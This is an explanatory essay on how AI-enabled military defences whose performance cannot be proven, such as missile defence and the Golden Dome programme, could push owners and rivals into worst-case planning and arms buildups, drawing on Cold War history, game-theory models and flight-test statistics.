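# How AI defences that cannot be proven to work could push rivals to plan for the worst

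## What is the worry about defences that cannot be proven to work?

An AI-enabled defence uses artificial intelligence to help stop an attack. It might pick out a warhead from decoys and assign an interceptor to it, shut an intruder out of a computer network, or speed the design of a vaccine against an engineered disease. Governments want such systems for attacks that have never happened and that nobody can rehearse, so nobody can prove beforehand that the defence would work.

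The worry is that doubt about whether a defence works could lead both the state that has it (the owner) and the state whose attack or retaliation it could stop (the rival) to build more weapons, without making either safer. The rival's planners cannot rule out that the defence works, so they add weapons to get past it. The owner's planners cannot be sure it will work, so they keep every weapon they would have wanted without it and add others to match the rival. Both are doing worst-case planning, which means sizing forces for the most dangerous plausible estimate of the other side's capability instead of the most likely one.

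Suppose, as an invented example, that the rival wants 50 warheads to reach their targets, and that the defence engages every warhead and stops each with the same probability p. The rival has to send 50/(1 − p) warheads for 50 to arrive on average. If both governments know that p is 0.8, the rival sends 250 and 50 arrive. If both know that p is 0.1, the rival sends 56 and again 50 arrive. In both cases the owner has wasted its money, but no more warheads land than before. Now suppose both governments know only that p is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.8. A cautious rival assumes 0.8 and builds 250 warheads. A cautious owner assumes 0.1 and expects 225 of them to land, four and a half times as many as without a defence. The increase comes from uncertainty about how good the defence is, rather than from the defence itself. Real defences run out of interceptors and real arsenals serve other purposes,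 so these figures are not evidence about any actual pair of states.

### Deterrence, and why a shield can look like a threat

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading an opponent from attacking by making the likely penalty outweigh any gain. It rests on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. In his 1967 "Mutual Deterrence" speech, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara insisted that this capability had to be real and that a potential attacker had to believe in it. American forces on alert then carried more than 2,200 weapons. By McNamara's figures, 400 of them delivered on the Soviet Union would have destroyed over a third of its population and half its industry. When two states can do this to each other even after being hit, a first strike is suicidal. Strategists call this condition mutual assured destruction.

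A state that relies on retaliation therefore has reason to fear anything that could block it. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace listed three ways an opponent could do this. It could destroy the whole arsenal before launch, disable the command and communications networks that carry launch orders, or strengthen its missile defences until the threat of retaliation was no longer credible.

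Missile defence looks most threatening when combined with an attack on the rival's arsenal. Lalwani judged that American defences would probably stop a lone intercontinental missile, but that their hit rate would fall dramatically against a barrage. A state hit by a surprise attack could fire back only the missiles that survived, and even a mediocre defence might be enough against those. So a government can reasonably fear a defence that would plainly fail against its full arsenal.

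This puzzle came up repeatedly in the 1980s, in the argument over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the American missile defence research programme announced in 1983. A writer in The New York Review of Books asked why a space-based defence that was unlikely to work should bother the Russians so much, and cited McNamara's suggestion that they most feared an American first-strike capacity. Supporters of SDI thought this fear was baseless. The Heritage Foundation, in *The Strategic Defense Initiative*, called the programme a shield and not a sword, and argued that it could not enable the United States to strike first because the ratio of American missiles suited to a first strike was low. That may have been right about American forces at the time, but it would not have settled the matter for a Soviet planner, who had to size an arsenal against the forces the United States might have later.

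Such fears could lead to an arms race, which plays out over years of spending and production, or to a crisis in which someone strikes, which could take hours. States can race for decades without either side gaining anything by attacking. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) adopts the economist Thomas Schelling's definition, under which a nuclear balance is stable only if neither side could, by striking first, destroy the other's ability to strike back. First-strike stability, in the slightly wider sense now common, is a condition in which neither side gains enough by going first to be tempted or frightened into it. When it breaks down, a state might launch a preemptive attack to forestall one it believes is imminent, or a preventive attack to forestall a future shift in power.

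The two harms are separate, but one can contribute to the other. Winter-Levy pointed out that a state worried about its retaliatory forces may drive its mobile launchers faster, cut back its radio signals, or give lower-ranking officers the authority to launch. Each step protects the state's ability to strike back but makes an accident more likely.

### Three ways a defence can be unverifiable

The simplest case is a defence that its owner cannot test realistically. The computer scientist David Parnas made this objection to missile defence after resigning from an SDI advisory panel in June 1985. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) wrote that the battle-management software would have to pick out warheads and decoys whose characteristics nobody could know for certain before the battle, over communication channels that the attacker might have damaged. Its builders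 would have to write their assumptions about the enemy into the code, and the enemy could then make those assumptions false. Other military software becomes reliable through repair in the field, and programmers had flown by helicopter to Navy ships to fix it, but a missile war would be over before anyone could fix anything. The AI pioneer John McCarthy disagreed. A draft reply, *Computing for SDI* (1985), argues that no law of computer science prevents the verification of even the most complex programs, though the work would need a simulated environment and perhaps a long time. McCarthy was right about the programs, but a simulation can only include the attacks that its designers have thought of.

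Sometimes the owner of a defence has good test results but cannot show them without weakening it. For example, an AI system that detects intrusions into a military network might catch nine out of ten in realistic exercises. To convince a rival, the owner would have to show which intrusions it caught, and the rival would then learn which ones get through. States often signal strength by displaying their weapons, but in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), Erica Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, argues that this is especially hard with AI because it is opaque and states have incentives to keep it secret.

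Or the rival may be unable to judge from outside how well a defence works. Suppose a state builds laboratories, stockpiles protective drugs and trains AI models to design vaccines quickly. Its rival can count the buildings and perhaps the doses, but cannot tell how well the vaccines would protect against an agent that nobody has yet released. The same problem arises wherever software matters more than hardware. Winter-Levy noted that a rival would see a state building missile defences or filling an ocean with sensors, and would have time to respond, but might see almost no sign of a leap in the AI that the state uses to process intelligence it already has.

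These conditions often occur together, but they have different effects. If a defence is secret but its owner can test it in private, the owner knows how well it works and has no reason to assume it will fail, so only the rival is left in doubt. The worry requires both sides to plan pessimistically, so it applies in full only to defences that even the state that built them cannot reliably test.

### Where the idea came from

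The argument about how a rival would respond dates from the 1960s debate over anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, the Cold War term for missile defence. In a draft memorandum to President Johnson in December 1966, McNamara advised against a deployment meant to blunt a Soviet attack. He argued that it would force the Soviet Union to enlarge its offensive forces, leaving the United States with no lower risk of attack and no meaningful reduction in the damage if one came. The following June he made the case against missile defences to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin was bemused, according to the National Security Archive (2021). McNamara made the argument publicly that September, in the same speech that set out assured destruction. The U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) calls it the "action-reaction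 phenomenon", the name it has kept. The speech also announced that the United States would deploy an ABM system, though not the heavy one that McNamara had warned would provoke the Soviets.

McNamara's argument holds even for a defence that everyone knows to be good. A rival would still build to cancel it out, as in the example above where p is 0.8 and 50 warheads still arrive. Doubt about how well the defence works adds to this buildup because, as McNamara said in the same speech, security "depends upon assuming a worst plausible case". A planner who follows that rule responds to the best performance the defence might have, however well it actually works.

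The worry about how an unproven defence affects its owner came out of the SDI debate, and Parnas stated it most plainly. In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (1986), Parnas argued that only actual use could show the software to be correct, and that a shield nobody trusts does not allow its owner to abandon deterrence. The United States would therefore have kept its missiles. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), Parnas added a worry about rivals, warning that work on SDI would stimulate counter-developments and more nuclear weapons. This was a software engineer's prediction about how governments behave, and it has to be checked against the Soviet record.

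Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to AI in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), which drew on three workshops that RAND held in 2017 with nuclear specialists and AI researchers. They concluded that the effect of AI on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries believe AI can do as on what it can actually do. A system for tracking and targeting an enemy's missile launchers, they wrote, "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". That sentence concerns finding weapons in order to destroy them, so it does not directly apply to defences, which threaten an enemy's ability to retaliate in a different way. Geist and Lohn discussed defences only briefly, remarking that the pursuit of advanced military capabilities can cause an arms race even if the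 technology is not viable, "as in the historical case of missile defense".

Geist and Lohn's summary of the workshop debates comes closer to this worry. One camp, which they labelled Alarmists, held that "algorithms that barely work would alarm adversaries and could fail if used". Another, the Subversionists, stressed that an adversary might trick the AI, and thought this could sometimes be stabilising. A rival that is confident it can fool a defence does not need to build more weapons to overwhelm it. The participants agreed that advanced AI could severely upset the nuclear balance but not on how or why, so the study is best read as informed opinion and a source of hypotheses.

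### Who argues what now

Few current writers specifically address defences that cannot be proven to work. Most write about AI and nuclear stability in general, but their positions are relevant in different ways.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect second-strike forces to survive advances in AI, because countermeasures are often cheap and an attacker would have to be nearly certain that capabilities it could never test would work. They still expect costly arms races along the way. Lonergan thinks AI will have no uniform effect on deterrence, and sees opacity as a basic obstacle to judging what an opponent can do. In Lonergan's summary, Geist has since argued that AI may serve military deception better than detection and so help deterrence to hold. By contrast, Lonergan summarises Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang as arguing that a state that sees a rival approaching superintelligent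 AI might be tempted into a disarming preventive strike. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that nations would have an incentive for preventive war if they merely believed that a rival's AI would give it decisive superiority.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz is the most cautious about the evidence. AI is so new to nuclear forces, Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, that even a weak empirical claim about its effect on stability is hard to make. Horowitz expects states to take fewer dangerous risks with AI the more confident they are in their second-strike forces. The paper also distinguishes a "hype period", when people think a technology works better than it does, from a "trust gap", when it works better than they think. Horowitz applies these terms to one community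 of users at a time, as stages that a technology passes through. The worry about unverifiable defences requires two communities to be in different states at once, with the rival more confident in the system than its owner is. An owner in a hype period would pose a different danger, because it might take risks while relying on a defence that does not work, rather than arm out of caution.

### What evidence could settle

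The worry combines four claims, and a person can accept some and reject others. Winter-Levy and Lalwani, for instance, expect the arms buildup but doubt that a disarming strike would become attractive.

1. The rival credits the defence with more than the owner does. Intelligence estimates, test reports and planning papers from both sides can show this. The claim fails where both governments privately held the same opinion, or where the owner was the one who overrated its system.
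2. The rival, the owner or both build more weapons as a result. Timing is weak evidence, since states also arm for prestige, for domestic politics and against third countries. Documents in which planners tie a number of warheads or a type of decoy to the defence are much stronger, and so is a programme that shrinks once the defence does.
3. Doubt about the defence increases the pressure to strike first. No state has ever launched a nuclear attack on another nuclear power, so the evidence has to come from models, from the record of past crises and from changes in how quickly forces stand ready to fire. Doubt might also work the other way, since an owner unsure of its shield has a reason not to start a war behind it.
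4. Limits on defences reduce the buildup. The main test is the ABM Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missile defences. If fear of defences was driving the growth of offensive forces, that growth should have slowed once the treaty removed the fear.

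## Why would the owner and its rival judge the same defence differently?

A rival can plan as though a defence works better than its owner expects, even when neither government has misread the evidence. They can study the same tests and agree on the odds that the defence will work, yet prepare for opposite outcomes because a mistake would have different consequences for each.

The rival has reason to plan on a high intercept probability (the chance that the defence stops one incoming warhead it engages) and the owner on a low one, because the more dangerous mistake is different for each. A rival that underrates the defence may lose its deterrent, since too few of its warheads would get through and the owner might realise this. If it overrates the defence, it only buys missiles it does not need. The owner may be destroyed if it overrates its defence and relies on it, whereas underrating it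 only means keeping weapons it could have done without.

American intelligence officers reasoned like this in the early Cold War, though about Soviet missiles and bombers rather than defences. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter published by the CIA, Raymond Garthoff explains that they leaned towards the worst plausible case because an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would supposedly bring only "over insurance". In December 1957, soon after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, they forecast up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but the actual number that year was four.

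Garthoff's main criticism is that these officers treated the Soviet threat as fixed, when it depended partly on how the United States responded to their estimates. This weakens the argument that overestimating a rival does less harm than underestimating it. If a country buys extra weapons because of an overestimate and the rival reacts to them, the danger increases.

### The same odds, different plans

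Operations researchers have a standard rule for deciding how much to buy when buying too much and buying too little have different costs, as when a shop orders newspapers. The buyer should accept a chance of running short equal to the cost of one surplus unit divided by the combined cost of one surplus unit and one missing unit.

Suppose a rival wants 50 warheads to reach their targets, and both governments agree that the intercept probability is equally likely to be anything from 10% to 80%. If a missing warhead is no worse than a surplus one, the rival should plan on the middle of the range, 45%, and build 91 warheads. If a missing warhead is 19 times as bad, the rival should accept only a one-in-twenty chance of falling short, which means planning on 76.5% and building 213. An owner equally averse to overestimating its defence would plan on 13.5% and expect 184 of those 213 to land, even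 though both governments hold the same beliefs about the defence.

This calculation assumes that somebody can say how likely each value is. If nobody has tested a defence realistically, governments may know only the range of values. Economists call this ambiguity, and Daniel Ellsberg argued that people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown ones. Economists often model a cautious decision-maker as judging each option by the worst odds in the range.

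*Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* applies Ellsberg's kind of ambiguity to Taiwan. In its model, a firm American promise of protection would tempt Taiwan to spend less on its own forces, while American neutrality would invite a Chinese attack. Deterrence is strongest when the odds of American help are ambiguous, because China then behaves as if the United States would intervene and Taiwan behaves as if it would not. This closely parallels, in form, a rival and an owner planning from opposite ends of one range. But the split is useful in the Taiwan model because it deters China and keeps Taiwan armed, whereas with a missile defence each side's precautions are weapons that the other side has to answer.

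### What 50 warheads would take

At the extreme, each government plans for the end of the range that is worst for it, so the rival builds 250 warheads and the owner expects 225 to land. If the defence actually intercepts 40% of them, 150 land, which is fewer than the owner feared but three times the 50 the rival wanted. If both had known the true rate, the rival could have landed 50 by building only 84.

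Better information shrinks the buildup when it narrows the range around the truth:

| What both governments know | Warheads the rival builds | Warheads the owner expects to land | Warheads that land at a true 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 80% | 250 | 225 | 150 |
| 20% to 60% | 125 | 100 | 75 |
| 30% to 50% | 100 | 70 | 60 |
| 40% | 84 | 50 | 50 |

Most of the reduction comes from lowering the top of the range. The number of warheads the rival needs, 50/(1 − p), rises faster as p increases. Going from 10% to 11% adds less than one warhead, going from 80% to 81% adds 13, and a rival that could not rule out 90% would need 500. Proof that the defence stops at least 30% of warheads would reassure the owner, but the rival would still build 250 in case it stops 80%. To persuade the rival to build fewer, the owner would have to show that its defence cannot stop 80% of warheads, and it has good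 reasons to hide that limit.

The rival could try to find out for itself how well the defence works. In 1961, satellite photographs ended American fears of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour by showing how few launchers it had. Satellites can also count interceptors, but they cannot measure how often those interceptors would hit. Spies might learn more. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, expects a state with spies inside its adversary's leading AI project to have decent knowledge of the adversary's capabilities. But if the owner's own engineers cannot say whether their system would stop 10% or 80% of warheads, spies will not find the answer in their files. A stolen copy of the software might provide it, because the rival could test the software against its own decoys, which it knows better than the owner does.

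The example assumes that the defence engages every warhead exactly once, and it counts only warheads that have survived any earlier attack on the rival's arsenal. If the owner had only 100 interceptors and used each on a different warhead, the rival would need far fewer warheads: 130 instead of 250 if 80% of the interceptors hit, and 150 even if all of them did. Doubt about performance therefore matters less when the rival can count the interceptors and knows that the owner cannot quickly build more.

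The rival can also respond without adding warheads. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), written for the US Congress, lists possible Soviet responses to an American defence, including decoys, attacks on the defence itself, bombers and cruise missiles that avoid it, and negotiation. The choice should depend partly on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of adding to the defence with the cost of overcoming the addition. Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms control adviser, wanted any new defence to be cheap enough to expand that the other side would have no incentive to add weapons.

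Nobody can apply Nitze's test to a defence of unknown quality. In the example, putting one more warhead on target takes five extra warheads if the defence intercepts 80% of them, but little more than one if it intercepts 10%. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that if the cost ratio between offence and defence was ambiguous, the two sides might go through many expensive rounds of measures and countermeasures before it became obvious that continuing was futile.

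### What formal models predict

Game theorists have studied how states behave when they are unsure of one another's strength, and some of their results count against the worry. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that decides whether to invest in advanced weapons, learns privately whether the investment has succeeded, and then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. A big power then decides whether to attack. It may be a dove that never attacks, a hawk that always wants to attack, or an opportunist that wants to attack only if the small power is unarmed. There is also a small chance that the small power's leader is a "crazy" type who might share weapons with terrorists, so revealing weapons can provoke an attack as well as deter one.

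In the cases Baliga and Sjöström concentrate on, full disclosure makes the small power always invest in weapons, because an opportunist would attack if it knew the small power was unarmed. Without inspections, the opportunist's doubt gives even an unarmed state some protection. Hidden weapons cannot prevent an attack in this model, but they reduce the damage if one comes. An ordinary leader therefore gains from investing only if the chance of attack is greater than the cost of the weapons programme divided by the product of its chance of success and the damage the weapons would prevent. If the programme is expensive enough, the small power invests less often than under disclosure, and every type of big power can be better off, but some opportunists attack a state that turns out to be armed.

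Baliga and Sjöström mention Saddam Hussein, who told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but refused to remove outsiders' doubts because he believed the truth would embolden his enemies. The owner of a doubtful defence might likewise rely on its rival's uncertainty in place of additional interceptors, and so build less than feared. But the big power in Baliga and Sjöström's model can only attack or hold back. It cannot enlarge its own arsenal, so the model leaves out the rival's buildup, which matters most here. The small power in the model also knows whether its weapons exist, whereas the owner of an untestable defence does not know whether the defence works.

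In an earlier model by the same economists, *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004), two players simultaneously decide whether to acquire new weapons. Nearly all players would prefer that neither side arm, but would arm if they expected the other to. Because they are unsure of each other's preferences, fear can spread. A nervous player arms in case its opponent does, which gives a slightly less nervous opponent a reason to arm too. The players in this model doubt each other's motives rather than a weapon's performance, but an unverifiable defence could cause the initial fear.

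In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) ask why states would create uncertainty about their own strength. In their models, two states start with no private information, invest in military capacity, and then bargain in a crisis, going to war if the bargaining fails. Across a large class of such models, the states have incentives to keep each other guessing about how strong they are, even though this creates a risk of war. Better testing might therefore not reduce a rival's uncertainty about a defence, because an owner that learned exactly how well its system worked could still keep the result secret.

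Having more than one adversary is another reason for secrecy. In *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, Hummel (2015) considers a state with one adversary that would attack if the state were weak and another that would attack preemptively if it were becoming strong. The state may then prefer to reveal nothing, depending on how hawkish the adversaries are and how good their intelligence is. The owner of a missile defence could be in a similar position if it wanted a small nuclear state to believe the defence works and a large one to believe the defence does not threaten that larger state's deterrent.

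Governments can sometimes reveal secrets without losing much. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey, 2015) gives the example of Bismarck, who in 1887 showed the Russian ambassador a secret treaty with Austria to strengthen his position in negotiations. But an owner that has never been able to test its defence realistically has no comparable evidence to show, however willing it is to share.

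Openness about military investments can help to keep the peace. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) finds that when a state's investments are perfectly transparent, the threat of preventive war deters it from building up fast enough to cause a large shift in power. If the state can invest undetected, it may be tempted to finish a new capability before its rival finds out, and the rival, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence. Software upgrades are hard to see from outside, so a rival might worry about ones that do not exist. Such worries might not lead a nuclear-armed rival to attack, because its victim could retaliate.

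Uncertainty can also encourage restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic study of competition between two countries to build superintelligence, cites earlier work in which greater uncertainty about who is ahead makes a moratorium stable in more cases. That result concerns a race to build one technology first, rather than a contest between weapons and a shield. In these models, doubt about capabilities can lead to more arming, substitute for it or discourage it, depending on what each side knows and how it can respond.

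### Owners that trust too much and rivals that do not believe

The pattern reverses if the owner is in a hype period and believes in its defence. In Horowitz's model, the hype period and the trust gap lead to a third stage, calibration, when experience has brought users' expectations into line with the technology's performance. Excessive trust in the hype period leads to automation bias, the habit of letting a machine make judgements that people should make themselves. Horowitz gives the example of the American Patriot, a defensive system involved in deadly friendly-fire incidents in 2003 after its operators wrongly trusted it to tell friend from foe. Horowitz also cites an experiment in which people used a very reliable but imperfect automated aid to monitor a system. They did worse than people without the aid because they missed events it failed to flag and followed its advice even when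 reliable instruments contradicted it.

In the 50-warhead example, an overconfident owner assumes, as its rival does, that the defence will stop 80% of warheads. It expects 50 of the rival's 250 warheads to land and sees less need for more weapons of its own. If the defence actually stops only 40%, 150 will land, three times as many as the owner planned for.

Horowitz calls the three-stage model notional and says that not all technologies follow it. The model is especially uncertain for a defence against a large nuclear attack, because calibration comes from knowledge and experience, and nobody has experience of stopping such an attack. An owner might therefore remain overconfident, or needlessly doubtful, for as long as it has the system. Horowitz does give one reason to expect doubt, at least in the United States, where fear that AI-enabled systems will be hard to validate is a key obstacle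 to the military adopting them.

The rival may also fail to take the defence seriously. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that policymakers without concrete evidence or experience of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction, which may reduce the risk of preventive war. Governments could react similarly to a novel AI defence. A rival that expected the defence to stop 10% of warheads would build only 56, and if the defence actually stopped 40%, just 34 would land. This would avoid a buildup but leave the rival's deterrent weaker than it realised. An overconfident owner would expect only 11 to land.

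An organisation's interests can push its estimate of a defence up or down. In the owner's government, the offices and firms building the defence benefit from reports that it works, while the services that operate missiles and bombers have reason to doubt it. In the rival's government, weapons makers gain when officials take a foreign defence seriously, as parts of the Soviet defence industry did over SDI. These interests can therefore produce the same pattern of estimates as the unequal consequences of error would, even if no one has weighed those consequences.

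The missile gap suggests that both influences can operate together. In June 1961, US Air Force intelligence still forecast up to 1,450 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1966. The Soviet force levelled off at 209 launchers between 1963 and 1965. Army and Navy intelligence gave far lower and more accurate figures throughout. The Air Force's forecasts fit its interests, because a large Soviet missile force strengthened the case for its own missiles and bombers. But the CIA, which had no missile force to fund, also took what Garthoff calls a "high middle position". Garthoff attributes the exaggeration mainly to poor information and a preference for worst-case assumptions.

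American estimates were also sometimes too low. In 1960, American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union required 250 medium- and intermediate-range missile launchers, but it eventually deployed 709. They also tended to underestimate how much air defence Soviet leaders thought they needed. According to Garthoff, the analysts gave priority to weapons that could reach the United States and failed to see how much forces in Europe mattered to Moscow. Planners may assume the worst about the threats they care about most and underestimate others.

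### When the asymmetry should hold

The rival's caution should have the largest effect when its surviving arsenal is small. Suppose a state wants 50 warheads to get past a defence that stops 80% of them. With 1,500 surviving warheads, it could deliver 300 and would not need to build more, but with 100 it could deliver only 20. The arms control group Deep Cuts reports that possible future improvements to American and Russian missile defences considerably influence how Russia, France and the United Kingdom size their forces, and that China seems to share these concerns. France and the United Kingdom fit the argument well because their arsenals are small. Russia's is much larger, but its planners appear to fear that an American attack would destroy a major part of it before the rest reached the defences.

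Long production times also make caution more likely. A state that needs a decade to build missiles has to plan against the defence its rival may have in ten years, which is more uncertain than the rival's present defence. Deep Cuts judges that Russia's incremental improvements to the Moscow system pose no significant threat to American nuclear forces, but the prospect of longer-term improvements creates uncertainty. American planners faced a similar problem in the 1960s with an earlier version of the Moscow system.

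For the owner to plan around a low estimate of how well the defence works, its leaders must hear from people who doubt the system, and they must treat it as insurance against a war they are still trying to avoid. A leader who has promised the public a working defence may find this hard. For the rival to build extra warheads, it must be able to afford them and consider them more dependable than decoys or other ways around the defence. Both governments are also more likely to plan for the worst if they blame officials for leaving the country exposed but not for provoking the other side to arm.

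## Can an AI-enabled missile defence be tested well enough to convince anyone?

The gap between a cautious owner's plans and a cautious rival's depends on the range of intercept probabilities that tests leave open. That range is still very wide after a quarter of a century of flight tests of the system that now protects the United States against intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). AI might improve such a system, but it also creates new reasons to doubt that good test results would carry over to a war.

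### How an intercept works, and what AI could do

An ICBM launched from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston. According to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2022, revised February 2025), the missile's engines would burn for three to five minutes (the boost phase), its warhead would coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes (midcourse), and the final fall through the atmosphere would last about a minute. Before the warhead lands, the defence has to detect the launch, track the missile, tell the warhead from the objects around it, assign an interceptor and hit the warhead.

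Infrared satellites detect a missile launch by the missile's bright exhaust. Radars and other satellites then track the missile while software predicts its path. AI could combine faint signals from many sensors. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy expected it to improve the predictions and speed up decisions after a launch. Engineers can test these steps fairly well because every space launch and foreign missile test gives the sensors a real rocket or missile to track.

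Telling warheads from decoys, which engineers call discrimination, is much harder. In space, no air slows light objects more than heavy ones, so a balloon, a spent rocket stage and a warhead all follow the same path. The atmosphere strips away light decoys only in the last ten seconds or so before the warhead explodes. Until then, the defence has to rely on small differences in how objects reflect radar, give off heat or tumble. Machine learning is good at finding such differences if it has examples to learn from.

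Suppose ten warheads arrive with 200 decoys, and an AI classifier recognises 95% of the warheads but mistakes 5% of the decoys for warheads. It would flag about 20 objects, and a defence with 40 interceptors could fire two at each. If the enemy used unfamiliar decoys that fooled the classifier half the time, the classifier would flag about 110 objects, and 40 interceptors could cover little more than a third of them. Most of the warheads would get through, even though the interceptors were as accurate as before.

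Once the defence has a list of targets, it must decide how many interceptors to fire at each and how many to save for later waves. The US government has been most explicit about AI's role at this stage. Lieutenant General Heath Collins (2026), director of the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency, told Congress in April that the agency was embedding AI and machine learning across the "kill web", the network that links sensors to weapons. He said this would improve weapon allocation, especially against large raids in several waves.

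The interceptor finally releases a kill vehicle, which uses its own sensors to steer into the warhead. The Next Generation Interceptor, due in 2030, will carry several kill vehicles and, according to Collins, will engage multiple objects autonomously.

Small weaknesses add up over these steps. A defence that succeeds nine times in ten at each of the five would stop only 59% of warheads. Even a thorough test of one step therefore provides little evidence of how well the whole defence would work.

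### What Golden Dome is so far

President Trump's executive order of January 2025 called for a defence of the whole United States against missiles of every kind launched by "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". The resulting programme, Golden Dome, has narrower immediate aims. In September 2026 its director, General Michael Guetlein, said it was giving priority to defending against attacks by rogue states and "decapitation", a surprise attack on the country's leaders. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a first stage, due by 2028, that links existing systems, and a second, due by 2035, that adds new technologies such as directed energy weapons.

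The Pentagon has not published the design, and cost estimates differ widely. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) report *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. A CBO official told Breaking Defense (2026) that CBO had priced a system that could meet the goals of the executive order, not the one Guetlein's office is building. The Pentagon had refused CBO's requests for briefings.

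Most of the cost in the CBO's estimate is for interceptors in orbit, which would try to hit missiles while their engines were still burning. Because the interceptors circle the Earth, only a few are near a launch site at any moment. According to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*, the CBO's version needs 7,800 interceptors to engage ten missiles at once. Tom Karako, a missile defence specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the number and type of interceptors were assumptions.

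Tests so far have mainly covered software and connections. The Golden Dome office held its first two large tests in 2026, one of them in June at White Sands in New Mexico. According to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), the tests checked the command-and-control software and new links between sensors and weapons, over the longest distances the programme's officials had tried. In November the deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said the command system had "passed with flying colors", but DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) noted that few details were available. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests of parts for the orbiting interceptors. In the next round, starting in 2027, they must fly an interceptor to a chosen point in space, which falls far short of showing that it can hit an accelerating missile.

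The Missile Defense Agency both helps build Golden Dome and leads its testing. It plans to combine flight, ground and cyber tests and to hold test events at least every three months. A separate Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, independently checks such work. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 to 46. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said the office's decision to add Golden Dome to its oversight list was the final provocation. Defense Daily reported that Hegseth told a senator the concerns behind the cuts were "not specific to Golden Dome" and went back years.

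The testing office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and the programmes it oversees from 265 to 173, according to findings by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, cited in a letter to the Pentagon from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Several of the dropped programmes are space and missile defence efforts that might feed into Golden Dome, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The GAO concluded that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, though it had not confirmed a case, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. By the end of August 2026, the office had also removed all its public reports from its website, according to Terrill's (2026) *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*.

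### What about twenty flight tests can show

The existing homeland system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, has a few dozen interceptors in Alaska and California. From 1999 to the end of 2023, it hit its target in about 12 of about 20 intercept tests, depending on which early trials one counts.

Suppose it was 12 out of 20, and treat each test as an independent trial with the same chance of success. The standard 95% confidence interval then runs from 36% to 81%. If the true rate were below 36%, a run of 12 or more hits would be very unlikely, and if it were above 81%, so would a run of 12 or fewer. In the example of a rival that wants 50 warheads to land, a rival planning against the top of this interval would build about 260, and an owner planning on the bottom would expect about 170 of those to get through. The invented range in that example had its top at 80%, so two decades of real tests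 would give a cautious rival no reason to build less. (In practice the rival could also count the interceptors, which are far too few to engage 260 warheads.)

More tests would help only slowly. With 48 hits in 80 tests, the interval would shrink to between 48% and 71%, and the rival would still build about 170 warheads. The extra 60 tests would take about 70 years at the past rate of less than one a year, or 15 years if each of the agency's planned quarterly events included an intercept attempt, which the agency has not promised. The interceptor would change before then. The Next Generation Interceptor is due to enter service in 2030, after an experimental flight in 2028 and the first two tests of the complete weapon in 2029. Even if both of those tests were hits, the true success rate could be as low as 16%.

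Defenders can make up for a mediocre interceptor by firing several at each warhead. If each interceptor has a 60% chance of success and they fail independently, four of them stop a warhead 97% of the time. But the true rate could lie anywhere in the interval, so with four interceptors fired at each of ten warheads, the chance of stopping all ten ranges from 16% to 99%.

The assumption that interceptors fail independently is also doubtful. In November 2017, according to the American Physical Society, a Saudi battery fired five Patriot interceptors at a single missile from Yemen, and the warhead still exploded at Riyadh's airport. If each interceptor had an independent 60% chance of hitting, all five would miss about once in a hundred attempts. A common cause, such as a tracking error or a misidentified target, is a more natural explanation. A decoy that fools one interceptor will probably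 fool the next, especially if both run the same software.

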